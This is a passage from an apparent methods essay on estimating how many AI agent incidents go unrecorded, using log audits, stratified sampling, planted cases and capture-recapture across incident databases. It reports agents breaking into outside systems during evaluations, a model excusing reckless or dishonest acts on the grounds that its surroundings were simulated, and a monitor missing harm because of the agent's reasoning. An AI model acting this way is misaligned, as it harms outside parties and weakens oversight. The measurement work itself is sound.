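An incident that never becomes public may still be on record, because the software that runs an agent usually logs each step, whether or not anyone is watching or anything goes wrong. People who study other hidden events rarely have such records. Criminologists, for example, have to estimate shoplifting from surveys or from the thieves who got caught. Someone with access to agent logs can read a random sample of runs and count the incidents, even if nobody noticed or reported them at the time. The logs also supply the exposure figure. The count is still accurate only if the logs are complete and the reader recognizes the incidents in them.

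### What hospital charts revealed

Medicine has the longest experience with this approach, because hospitals keep a chart on every patient and also ask staff to report harm. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) compared charts with staff reports in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*. They randomly sampled 795 adults who had stayed in three large American hospitals in October 2004. Reviewers searched each patient's chart for "triggers", clues such as an order to stop a medication, an abnormal lab result or a dose of an antidote. When they found a trigger, they looked more closely for harm, and a physician had to approve the finding.

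The researchers also collected the staff's own reports and ran software that searches for signs of harm in discharge codes, the standardized diagnoses that hospitals record when a patient leaves. At one hospital, a separate team read everything available on the sampled patients, which let the researchers estimate each method's sensitivity (the share of harmed patients it identified) and specificity (the share of unharmed patients it did not flag as harmed).

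| Method | Events found at three hospitals | Sensitivity at one hospital | Specificity at one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart review using triggers | 354 | 94.9% | 100% |
| Discharge codes, standard set | 35 | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Discharge codes, broader set | not used at all three | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Staff reports | 4 | 0% | 100% |

Chart review, the standard codes and staff reports together found 393 events, of which staff had reported about 1 percent. Neglect probably doesn't explain the low rate, since the researchers chose these hospitals for their well-established safety programs.

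Much of the gap came from disagreement about what counts as harm. Reviewers for the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) identified harm events in a national sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported those events. According to its report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the hospitals' systems had captured only 14 percent. Administrators said that staff did not consider another 61 percent reportable, and that staff usually reported events like the remaining 25 percent but had not done so this time. If we count only the events that staff considered reportable, the hospitals still captured only 14 out of every 39, or about 36 percent.

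A later study found some improvement. Hospitals failed to capture 49 percent of 299 harm events among patients discharged in October 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* (2025). HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) again attributes much of this to narrow definitions of harm. The inspector general also examined 94 of the captured events. Hospitals were required to report 15 of them to outside authorities but reported five, and they voluntarily reported another seven, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). These findings suggest that only about one harm event in 15 was reported outside the hospital, even with legal reporting duties in place.

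The 299 events came from an earlier chart review, HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022). Its final sample, drawn from a simple random sample of more than a million Medicare patients, covered 770 patients and 834 hospital admissions. Nurses screened every admission for triggers and flagged 220. A second reviewer re-screened the admissions the nurses had not flagged and added 24. The inspector general also automatically referred 149 unflagged admissions because the patient had returned to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the complete records for all 393 admissions and could add events the nurses had missed.

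From these 770 patients, the inspector general estimated that 25 percent of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm, or about 258,000 people in one month. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about three percentage points. But physicians never saw the other 441 admissions. If they had read a random 50 of those, the inspector general could have estimated how much harm both rounds of screening missed, instead of saying only that reviewers were unlikely to have found everything.

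A sample of the same size would probably miss rare incidents in agent logs. If one run in 10,000 produces an incident, 770 random runs have a 93 percent chance of containing none.

### Anthropic's searches

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet. Because it was looking for very rare events, it searched for suspicious transcripts instead of sampling at random. It reported three incidents across six runs, or about 4 harmful runs per 100,000.

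The July review relied on an AI agent to search the logs, partly for speed, and it missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the January run behind the fourth incident. Even a careful check of the search's accuracy within the 141,006 transcripts would not have revealed an incident in any other transcript. An audit therefore has to begin with an inventory of every system that produces logs, checked against an independent record such as computing bills.

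Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations, training runs and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of a task). A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

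This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's tests and training had not produced dozens more break-ins of the same kind, but much weaker evidence about other incidents. The first scan would miss an agent that wrecked a database inside a closed network if its log contained no public address. The severity threshold also excludes milder cases. The visa applications that Anthropic discovered later in September may have fallen below that threshold, or the search may have missed them.

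### How much an empty sample can rule out

The first scan left about 471.8 million transcripts unflagged. A natural check would be to read some of them at random. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 and find no incident. If a share p of all unflagged transcripts contained incidents, the chance of drawing none in n random transcripts would be:

chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For large samples it is very close to 3 ÷ n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. With 10,000 transcripts the limit is 3 in 10,000, which sounds reassuring until we multiply it by 471.8 million and get about 141,500 incidents. (The resemblance to the size of the July search is a coincidence.)

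| Random unflagged transcripts read, with no incident found | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit among 471.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | about 141,500 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | about 14,200 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | about 1,400 |
| 9.2 million | 1 in 3.1 million | about 150 |

The sample in the last row is as large as the whole second stage of Anthropic's search. Even a sample of that size would not rule out up to about 150 incidents.

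These limits are the highest incident counts that the sample alone cannot rule out, so the first limit does not mean that 141,500 incidents are likely. An agent can hardly break into an outside system over the internet without some address appearing in its log, so the unflagged transcripts should contain almost no such break-ins. For incidents that leave no such trace, the random sample may be the only evidence available. The limits assume that reviewers recognize every incident they read. If reviewers catch only 80 percent, each limit rises by a quarter, and the first becomes about 177,000.

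Finding all four known incidents again is also only limited evidence that the search has high sensitivity. If its sensitivity is s, it finds all four with probability s⁴. That probability is 5 percent when s is 0.47, so the one-sided 95 percent lower limit on sensitivity is only 47 percent. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

Counting the seven harmful runs instead of the four incidents would raise the lower limit to 65 percent, but four of those runs attacked the same target, so those four are hardly separate tests. The known cases were probably also easier to find than an average incident, because Anthropic had already found them by looking for internet access, all four came from one partner's evaluations, and the people who designed the wider search knew what they looked like. Even the 47 percent limit applies only to incidents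 that resemble these four.

### When false alarms outnumber incidents

A company that monitors its agents automatically might hope to skip the reading and calculate the base rate from the number of alerts. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, does this when the monitor's sensitivity and specificity are known:

true rate = (share of runs flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

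The numerator removes the expected false alarms, and the denominator allows for the incidents that the monitor misses.

If 1 in 10,000 runs contains an incident, 1,000,000 runs contain 100. A monitor with 90 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity flags 90 of those, along with about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless runs. Only 8 percent of the 1,090 flagged runs contain incidents, and the raw alert rate is nearly 11 times the base rate. The formula recovers the base rate, since (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) is almost exactly 1 in 10,000.

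This works only because we know the specificity exactly. Suppose it were 99.89 percent, but the analyst used 99.9. The monitor would raise 100 more false alarms, and the formula would count them as detections of real incidents, giving a total of 211 instead of 100. If the specificity were 99.91 percent, the formula would give minus 11. To measure specificity to within 0.01 percentage points, the analyst would have to test the monitor on about 380,000 runs already known to be harmless.

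Hospitals can use much cruder tests because harm there is common. Where a third of patients suffer harm, about 70 percent of the flags from the broader set of discharge codes would be correct. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 2,100 flags from an equally accurate test would be correct.

Reading the 1,090 flagged transcripts by hand takes much less work and removes the false alarms, so the monitor's specificity no longer matters. The ten incidents that the monitor missed are harder to find because they are scattered among almost 999,000 unflagged runs.

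### Combining flags with a random sample

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) faced a milder version of this problem in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*. They wanted to know how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta had suffered a recurrence. Hospitals had flagged 83, but some of those flags were wrong and some recurrences had no flag. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 patients from the whole group, and trained staff checked the medical records. The estimate has two parts:

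estimated cases = flagged cases × share of checked flags that are real + cases found among sampled unflagged people ÷ share of unflagged people sampled

Of the 17 flagged patients in the sample, 14 had had a recurrence, so about 68 of the 83 flags were probably correct. Among the 183 unflagged patients in the sample, 17 had also had a recurrence. Since the sample covered 19 percent of all unflagged patients, those 17 represent about 88 recurrences among unflagged patients overall. The estimated total is 156 recurrences, with a 95 percent range of 119 to 199, and more than half of them had no flag. A calculation that treated every flag as correct gave 178.

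The random sample alone would have given 160, with a range of 113 to 206, so the flags added only a little precision. In simulations where only a third of the flags were correct, they added almost none, but the combined estimate still averaged close to the true figure of 100 cases. Treating the flags as correct gave an average of about 300. A company with a noisy monitor can therefore use this method safely, but will have to rely mainly on the random sample.

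Cancer had returned in about 15 percent of these patients. If only 1 in 10,000 agent runs contains an incident, a random sample of unflagged runs will usually contain none, and the second part of the estimate will be zero. The auditor needs to read more of the runs where incidents are likely without ignoring the rest.

### A stratified audit

The usual solution is to divide the runs into groups (strata) by the monitor's suspicion score and randomly sample each group at a different rate. The estimated number of incidents in each group is its total number of runs times the share of its reviewed runs that contained an incident. In this invented example, agents have completed 10 million runs and reviewers can read 32,000.

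| Monitor score | Runs | Reviewed | Incidents found | Estimated incidents | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 300 | about 230–370 |
| Medium | 490,000 | 10,000 | 4 | 196 | about 50–500 |
| Low | 9,500,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 to about 1,400 |

The estimated total is 496 incidents, or about 5 per 100,000 runs. A simple random sample of 32,000 runs would have contained one or two incidents on average, far too few to learn what kinds occur. Reading only the high-scoring runs would have found many incidents but missed two-fifths of the estimated total.

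Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. Adding up the ends of the three ranges gives a total between about 280 and 2,270, which overstates the uncertainty somewhat because the three estimates are unlikely to all err in the same direction. Reading another 2,000 high-scoring runs would barely narrow this range. The auditor needs to review far more low-scoring runs than people can read, so an AI reviewer should do a first pass and send anything suspicious to humans.

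Suppose an AI reviewer that catches 90 percent of incidents reads 2 million random low-scoring runs, and people check the runs it flags and confirm no incidents. The upper limit for the low-scoring group becomes 3 ÷ (2,000,000 × 0.9) × 9,500,000, or about 16 incidents instead of 1,400. The upper end for the whole audit falls to about 890, and the medium-scoring group becomes the main source of uncertainty.

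Anthropic has used a small version of this design, though not to count real-world harm. It wanted to know how often Claude Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts in training on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The company sampled episodes from families of related tasks, graded them, and weighted the results by the size of each family. It estimated that the behavior occurred in about 0.025 percent of training episodes, or one in 4,000, and was concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer. Developers can use the same method to estimate how often a rare behavior occurs without reading all their logs.

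### Planted cases and blind review

The limit of 16 incidents assumes that the AI reviewer catches 90 percent of incidents, and the auditor has to test this. The most direct way is to plant transcripts of known incidents among the ordinary ones and count how many the reviewer flags. The auditor can use transcripts of past incidents, or stage new incidents in a closed test environment and give their transcripts the same format, length and clutter as real logs. If the reviewer flags all of 29 planted transcripts, the lower 95 percent confidence limit on its sensitivity is 90 percent. If it flags all of 59, the limit rises to 95 percent.

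Anthropic did something similar on a much smaller scale by running part of its offline monitoring (which checks transcripts after a run) on three of its real incidents. The monitor would have flagged two, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 9 to 99 percent. It missed the third because the agent described its environment as simulated in its written reasoning, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. In that case, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the agent's actions, but about 50 percent once Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

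But removing the reasoning from every log would be a mistake, because in another of the three cases the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the agent had not mentioned the harm in its reasoning. It is more sensible to review each sampled run both with and without the reasoning, and to send it to a human if either version looks suspicious. This produces more false alarms, but a sample is small enough for people to check them.

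Planted cases test only for incidents that somebody thought to plant. If the AI reviewer actually caught 30 percent of incidents instead of 90, the limit of 16 would rise to about 48, which is tolerable. But the limit is meaningless for a kind of incident that the reviewer never recognizes. The auditor should therefore have people read some low-scoring runs in full, even though they will nearly always find nothing.

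The human reviewers should not know a run's score or whether it is a planted case. Someone who knows that a transcript scored low will expect it to be harmless and skim it, and someone who knows it scored high will look for reasons to agree. Planted cases also help keep reviewers attentive when real incidents are rare. At least two people should judge each doubtful run separately, using a written definition, before discussing it. The hospital reviews used detailed guidance and held ten conference calls to settle difficult cases, but the inspector general still warned that the results depended on physicians' judgment.

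Reading 32,000 transcripts at 15 minutes each would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. Some would take much longer, as the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. Reviewers would have to rely on AI-written summaries for runs that long. Because a summary can leave out the one command that did the damage, the planted cases should be summarized too.

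### What the logs leave out

A log audit measures the base rate only among runs whose logs the auditor can read. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its parameters) and run an agent on their own computer, in which case no company holds a transcript. These agents may well behave differently from those in a developer's logs, because their owners choose the safeguards and often the model's additional training. An auditor therefore can't simply apply the rate from a developer's logs to these agents.

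Even large developers may delete agAgents' logs before an auditor can sample them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) report in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. After a month, mostly flagged runs remain, so an auditor who wants a random sample of the others has to draw it within the 30 days and preserve those runs for review. Some approved business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic also had agreements under which the companies stored none of their data by default. An audit can't cover these customers, who may include the firms with the most sensitive data, unless they keep their own logs.

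Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for longer when agents handle money or have access to users' accounts, even if nobody has reported an incident. Keeping a small random sample of all runs for a year or two would also help estimate the incident rate. An auditor could then search the sample for kinds of incidents that nobody recognized at the time. Customers would have to accept that a stranger might read their transcripts, so companies would need to remove personal details first.

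Even a complete log may not show the harm. It may record that an agent deleted a folder, but not that the folder held someone's only copy of their accounts. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, the log of an agent operating a web browser consists of screen snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a site's data collection policy in an earlier session. That information could determine whether the agent did anything unauthorized. Hospital charts can also miss harm, and Classen and colleagues treat their count as a minimum because nobody had observed the patients' care directly.

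An auditor can find some of this harm by taking a random subsample of runs in which an agent changed, sent or deleted something and asking the owner of the affected account or system what happened next. If 1,000 inquiries revealed five incidents that reviewers had judged harmless from the log, the auditor could add 5 per 1,000 to the estimated rate for runs of that type. The auditor would still miss an incident if the owner hadn't noticed anything either, as was the case at the two organizations Anthropic reached in July.

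## Capture-recapture with two lists

Few people outside an AI developer can sample its logs, but anyone can compare two public lists of incidents. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists developed the method to count wild animals. They catch some fish in a lake, tag them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably contained about a third of the fish in the lake. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) lists more recent uses, including counts of people who inject drugs and of casualties in the Syrian conflict.

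### From the overlap to a total

Suppose list A contains 120 incidents, list B contains 90, and 30 are on both, so that 180 different incidents are known. A third of the incidents on B (30 of 90) are also on A. If A covers the same share of all incidents as it does of those on B, its 120 incidents are a third of the total, which must be 360. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

estimated total = incidents on A × incidents on B ÷ incidents on both = 120 × 90 ÷ 30 = 360

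The estimated hidden count is 360 minus the 180 known incidents, or another 180.

The formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, and it fails completely when there is none. Chapman's correction removes most of this bias by adding one to each count:

estimated total = (A + 1) × (B + 1) ÷ (both + 1) − 1 = 121 × 91 ÷ 31 − 1 ≈ 354

The usual standard error for Chapman's estimate is:

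√[(A + 1) × (B + 1) × (A − both) × (B − both) ÷ ((both + 1)² × (both + 2))] ≈ 44

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent interval of about 268 to 440. Lists of one specific kind of agent incident would be much shorter. With 12 incidents on A, 9 on B and 3 on both, the estimate would be about 32, and the interval would run from 18, the number of incidents already known, to about 50.

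These intervals allow only for chance. They are valid if the population is closed, the analyst matches records correctly, the lists are independent and every incident has an equal chance of being on a given list. Agent incidents are likely to violate all four assumptions.

### Closed population

A population is closed if both lists draw on the same fixed set of incidents. Suppose 30 incidents happen every month, or 360 in a year. Each list includes half of the incidents in its period, but A covers January to August and B covers May to December. Each then has 120 incidents, they share 30, and the formula gives 480, a third too high. The analyst can avoid this by keeping only incidents from months that both lists cover and freezing both lists on the same date. The January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6, for example, could not have been on any public list frozen in August.

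Different definitions cause the same problem. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public repository of incidents. Only AIAAIC also accepts "controversies" relating to AI. If 40 of the 120 entries on A were controversies that B's rules exclude, the correct calculation would be 80 × 90 ÷ 30, or 240 instead of 360.

Two lists can define incidents very differently. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) found 600 worker-related incidents in the OECD's monitor and 57 labour-related ones in the AI Incident Database. The OECD count covered only the United States since January 2023, and about 35 percent of it was future threats. The other count drew on the whole database and excluded harms that hadn't happened yet. An analyst couldn't use these two counts in the formula, even after counting the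 incidents that appear in both lists.

### Correct matching

Small matching errors have large effects on the estimate because the overlap is usually the smallest number in the calculation. If the analyst overlooks 10 of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 360 to 540. If the analyst instead matches 10 extra pairs of incidents that only look alike, the estimate falls to 270.

Agent incidents are easy to mismatch across databases. One database might file a break-in under the AI developer's name and another under the victim's, or one might treat 20 visa applications as a single incident and another as two. The usual rule for merging databases is to keep records apart when unsure. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gave this instruction to the AI models it used to combine three databases, because a wrong merge erases an incident, whereas a missed merge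 only leaves a duplicate. That is sensible for a catalogue, but in capture-recapture every missed match between lists inflates the estimated number of incidents missing from both.

### Independent lists and equal chances

Two lists are independent if being on A doesn't change an incident's chance of being on B. Suppose there are 600 incidents and A contains 120 of them. B includes 25 percent of the incidents on A, which is 30, but only 12.5 percent of the other 480, which is 60. The analyst sees lists of 120 and 90 with 30 in common, as before, and again estimates 360. The 95 percent interval of 268 to 440 doesn't contain the true total, and the analyst can't detect the error from the three counts.

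Lists can be dependent without any copying between them if some incidents are easier for everyone to find, which breaks the assumption of equal chances. In the table below, A includes 60 percent of newsworthy incidents and 12 percent of obscure ones, while B includes 40 percent and 10 percent. Within each group, being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other.

| Incidents | True number | On A | On B | On both | Lincoln-Petersen estimate |
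|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsworthy | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 |
| Obscure | 500 | 60 | 50 | 6 | 500 |
| All together | 600 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 360 |

With both groups combined, the two lists have the same coverage as in the previous example, 25 and 12.5 percent. Newsworthy incidents make up a sixth of the total but four-fifths of the overlap, which makes A's coverage look higher than it is. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer, but only if the analyst knows what made some incidents easier to find. The estimate for obscure incidents is also based on only six matches, so in practice it would be very uncertain.

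Sun and colleagues note that cancer researchers have the same difficulty with death certificates and hospital discharge records, because severe cases are more likely to appear in both. The problem is probably worse with two AI incident databases that rely on the press. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on substantially overlapping sources. Most of the database's contributors submit an incident after happening to read an article about it, and the OECD's software may well have processed the same article. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes AIAAIC as also drawing mainly on news and trade media, so replacing one of the lists with it would not help much.

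Both databases are therefore likely to include a dramatic failure by a famous company's chatbot in the United States and to miss an agent that slowly corrupts a small firm's records in a country whose press they barely cover. This kind of dependence makes the estimate too low, so the analyst can treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If one list covers mostly American incidents and the other mostly European ones, they will share few entries even if each is nearly complete for its own region.

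Sun and colleagues suggest replacing the assumption of independence with a plausible range for the odds ratio. This is the odds that an incident on A is also on B, divided by the same odds for an incident that isn't on A. With two lists, the total becomes:

estimated total = known incidents + odds ratio × (incidents only on A × incidents only on B ÷ incidents on both)

In this example, the estimated total is 180 + 180 × the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 means the lists are independent and gives a total of 360. When the true total is 600, the odds of being on list B are 1 to 3 for incidents on list A and 1 to 7 for the rest, so the ratio is 7/3 and the formula gives 600. An analyst who could say only that the ratio was between 1 and 5 would have to report a range of 360 to 1,080, before allowing for chance. Two lists can't narrow that range because they provide no information about the ratio.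 A third list can help because it allows models to estimate some of the dependence between lists.

### Incidents that neither list could include

Suppose that only 150 of the 600 incidents reach the press, and both lists consist entirely of press stories. A includes 80 percent of the 150, B includes 60 percent, and the lists are otherwise independent. The lists then contain 120 and 90 incidents and share 72. The estimate is 120 × 90 ÷ 72 = 150, which is the number of incidents that reached the press. The other 450 could not appear on either list, so the estimate would still be 150 if there were 45,000 of them.

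The same problem affects comparisons inside a company. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitor for internal coding agents had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). With invented figures of 200 confirmed incidents on the monitor's list and 20 staff reports, all of them also on the monitor's list, the estimate is 200 × 20 ÷ 20 = 200. The number of staff reports cancels out, so the formula estimates no incidents beyond the monitor's list.

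Even if staff noticed incidents at random, 20 matches out of 20 would show with 95 percent confidence only that the monitor catches at least 86 percent of incidents, so there could be up to about 232. But staff probably notice the easy cases, such as an agent that deletes the file they are working on. Both staff and the monitor could miss an agent that quietly uses the wrong credentials. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real use.

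A random sample of runs would make a much better second list. Ge and colleagues point out that drawing such a sample after the first list is complete makes the two lists independent by design. Subtle incidents are then as likely to be in the sample as obvious ones, even if the monitor's list contains only obvious ones. If reviewers of the sample found 40 incidents and only 10 were among the monitor's 200, the estimated total would be 800. But the company would need to review a great many runs, as in any audit of rare incidents.

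### The overlap between AI incident databases

No one appears to have published a count of agent incidents shared by two databases. For AI incidents of all kinds, Allmendinger and colleagues came close by combining the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They removed OECD records in which no harm had occurred and merged OECD duplicates into the matching entries in the two human-edited databases. This left 9,001 incidents, 2,872 from the edited databases and 6,129 from the OECD alone.

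The estimate also depends on how many of the 2,872 edited incidents the OECD's monitor had picked up. An overlap of 2,000 would give an estimated total of about 11,700, while an overlap of 500 would give about 38,100. Anyone with the merged source records could count the actual overlap. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a dataset that combines many public sources, refers to an official file linking AI Incident Database entries to OECD ones, which would be a useful starting point.

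Mengesha and colleagues searched both the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases involving chatbots and self-harm. For 2024 and 2025, they found 85 matching entries in the OECD's monitor, but only four individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles that combined many people's stories. The AI Incident Database had eight. If all four OECD cases were among the eight, the estimated total would be 8 × 4 ÷ 4 = 8, implying that no cases were missing from both databases. Yet they also estimated that millions of harmful conversations took place over those two years. Most presumably led to no visible injury, lawsuit or news story, so neither database could have included them.

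### What duplicate reports can reveal

Kumar and colleagues merged duplicate reports for their registry of agent incidents, but they reject treating those duplicates as recaptures. Their source channels overlap and are not random samples, so in their view an analyst cannot use duplicate reports to work out how many events "were never disclosed or never found".

They are clearly right about events that were never disclosed. An incident that a company keeps secret has no chance of appearing in any public channel. Their objection is less decisive for events that someone disclosed but the curators didn't find, because those events had some chance of inclusion. If two channels depend on each other only because both favor prominent cases, the overlap gives a rough minimum for the number of disclosed events. That minimum would be useful if it were well above the number already known.

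The registry's channels don't allow even that, because some overlap more than independent channels would and others overlap less. One channel is other incident databases, so an incident can enter the registry because the AI Incident Database listed it. This increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Security advisories and press reports probably cover different kinds of event. Of the 199 records that began with a researcher or vendor responsibly disclosing a flaw, only two involved realized harm, compared with 92 of the 110 attacks and attempts observed in the wild. Channels that cover different kinds of event will share few records, which raises the estimate. An analyst who pooled all the channels couldn't tell whether the result was too high or too low.

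The registry's data could still support a better analysis. Kumar and colleagues preserved the link between each candidate and its final record, so someone could work out which channels found each incident and compare two carefully chosen channels.

### A matching study

A useful matching study would cover a narrow population, such as incidents in which an AI agent caused actual harm to an outside party in the first half of 2026 and that became public by the end of that year. The AI Incident Database could be the first list. Comparing it with the OECD's monitor would be easy, but a list from court filings or the breach notices companies send to regulators would be better evidence because it depends less on editors' interest in a story. Journalists read those documents too, so the lists would not be fully independent.

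The researchers should remove ineligible entries and merge duplicates within each list before comparing the two. They should then search broadly for possible matches. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable method, developed for grouping news reports about AI. For each report, the software retrieves the 150 most similar reports by full text and another 150 by extracted facts, such as the people and AI system involved, the cause and the outcome. The search by facts can find a match even when two articles use very different wording. A second model then classifies whether each pair describes the same incident.

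The search for matching records should not depend heavily on dates. Allmendinger and colleagues grouped records without a shared link or identifier mainly by looking for similar text within 45 days. But where they knew both the date in the database and the date the harm began, the database date was a median of 117 days later. If one database dates an incident by when it happened and another by when the press covered it, their records of it could easily fall more than 45 days apart.

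Two people should independently mark every plausible pair as a match, a non-match or doubtful. The study should then report two estimates, one counting all the doubtful pairs as matches and one counting none. For lists of 120 and 90 with 25 certain matches and 10 doubtful pairs, these estimates would be about 309 and 432.

The researchers also need to record how each incident got onto each list. Suppose 12 of the 30 shared incidents were on B only because its editors had seen them on A. Removing those 12 from B leaves 78 incidents on B and 18 on both, and the estimate rises from 360 to 520. That may be too high, since B's editors might have found some of the 12 anyway, so the researchers should publish both figures.

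Finally, the researchers should record each incident's severity, country, language and amount of press coverage, and make separate estimates for prominent and obscure incidents if there are enough matches. If the obscure group has only two or three matches, they should give no separate estimate for it and present the overall figure as a likely minimum for incidents that had some chance of becoming public.

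## Capture-recapture with three or more lists

A third list can reveal some of the dependence between the first two. Suppose again that 600 incidents have occurred, that lists A and B hold 120 and 90 of them, and that 30 are on both. List C holds a fifth of all incidents, regardless of whether they are on A or B. Comparing the three lists divides the known incidents into seven groups.

| On A | On B | On C | Symbol | Incidents |
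|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | n111 | 6 |
| yes | yes | no | n110 | 24 |
| yes | no | yes | n101 | 18 |
| no | yes | yes | n011 | 12 |
| yes | no | no | n100 | 72 |
| no | yes | no | n010 | 48 |
| no | no | yes | n001 | 84 |
| no | no | no | n000 | unknown |

The lists contain 264 different incidents, and n000 is the hidden count. C is useful because 84 of its incidents are on neither A nor B, so among the incidents on C the analyst can see all four combinations of A and B. The odds ratio between A and B is 6 × 84 ÷ (18 × 12), or 7/3, which shows that they are dependent. If the odds ratio is the same for incidents that are not on C, then 24 × n000 ÷ (72 × 48) must also be 7/3. Solving for n000 gives the general formula:

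n000 = n111 × n100 × n010 × n001 ÷ (n110 × n101 × n011) = 6 × 72 × 48 × 84 ÷ (24 × 18 × 12) = 336

Adding the 264 known incidents gives the correct total of 600. Lists A and B alone gave an estimate of 360, and treating all three lists as independent would give about 507.

The formula comes from a log-linear model, the standard tool for comparing several lists. For each group, the model adds up a constant, a term for each list the incidents are on, and a term for each pair of those lists:

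log of expected incidents in a group = constant + list terms + pair terms

A pair term of zero means the two lists are independent after accounting for the other lists. Only the constant applies to incidents on no list, so it gives the hidden count. With three lists, the model has seven unknowns, which the seven counts determine exactly. This leaves no data to estimate an eighth term, the three-way interaction, which would let the dependence between A and B differ between incidents on C and incidents not on C. The formula assumes this term is zero.

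The estimate is imprecise because it relies heavily on the six incidents that are on all three lists. One more or one fewer would change the estimated hidden count by 56, and the 95 percent interval for the total runs from about 360 to 1,410. An analyst who knew that C was independent of the other two lists could drop the two pair terms that involve C, which is equivalent to merging A and B into one list of 180 incidents. Of those, 36 are also on C, so the estimate is again 180 × 120 ÷ 36 = 600, but the interval narrows to about 480 to 780. Analysts therefore have a strong incentive to drop terms, even when they don't know that the lists are independent.

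### A minimum from incidents seen once or twice

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a simpler calculation in 1987. Chao's lower bound uses only the number of incidents seen exactly once (f1) and exactly twice (f2):

hidden count ≥ f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

If 200 incidents were seen once and 40 were seen twice, at least 200² ÷ (2 × 40) = 500 were never seen. If few known incidents turned up a second time, a typical incident must have a low chance of turning up even once. The formula gives the hidden count itself when every incident is equally easy to find, and a minimum when some are harder to find than others.

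The bound holds if there were many chances to find each incident, each was unlikely to succeed, and one discovery didn't affect the next. With only a few lists, the analyst should multiply the result by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of lists. For three lists, that reduces 500 to 333. In the example above, where 204 incidents were on one list and 54 on two, the unadjusted formula gives 385, which is more than the 336 that were hidden. The adjusted formula gives 257.

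Copying between lists increases the number of incidents seen twice, which lowers the bound but leaves it valid. Errors that reduce repeat sightings are more dangerous because they can push the bound above the true number. If the analyst fails to match 10 of the 40 incidents seen twice, each is counted as two incidents seen once, and the bound rises from 500 to 807. Lists that specialize in different kinds of incident, or differ greatly in coverage, can also make the bound too high.

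### Migrant deaths in the central Mediterranean

The International Organization for Migration keeps a database of people who die or disappear on migration routes. Between February 2014 and December 2025, it recorded 1,562 deadly incidents on the sea route from North Africa to Europe, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) estimates how many the database missed.

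They had only one database, so they made four lists from it by grouping the sources it names for each incident by type. International organizations had reported 72 percent of the recorded incidents, news media 30 percent, aid groups 17 percent and governments 11 percent.

Zens and Sigman then used a latent-class model, which assumes that incidents belong to several unobserved types and infers those types from the data. The sinking of a large ship may be recorded by every kind of source, while a lost dinghy may be known only from survivors' accounts. The model treats the lists as independent within each type, but they can still be dependent across all incidents because some types are easier to find than others. They also gave each type its own distribution of deaths, which let them estimate deaths in unrecorded incidents. The mix of types could change between summer and winter and from year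 to year.

The model's estimates ranged from 2,170 to 2,952 deadly incidents and from 31,922 to 41,413 deaths. The database therefore contained 53 to 72 percent of the incidents but 62 to 81 percent of the deaths. The chance of being recorded was slightly above 60 percent for small incidents and about 75 percent for large ones.

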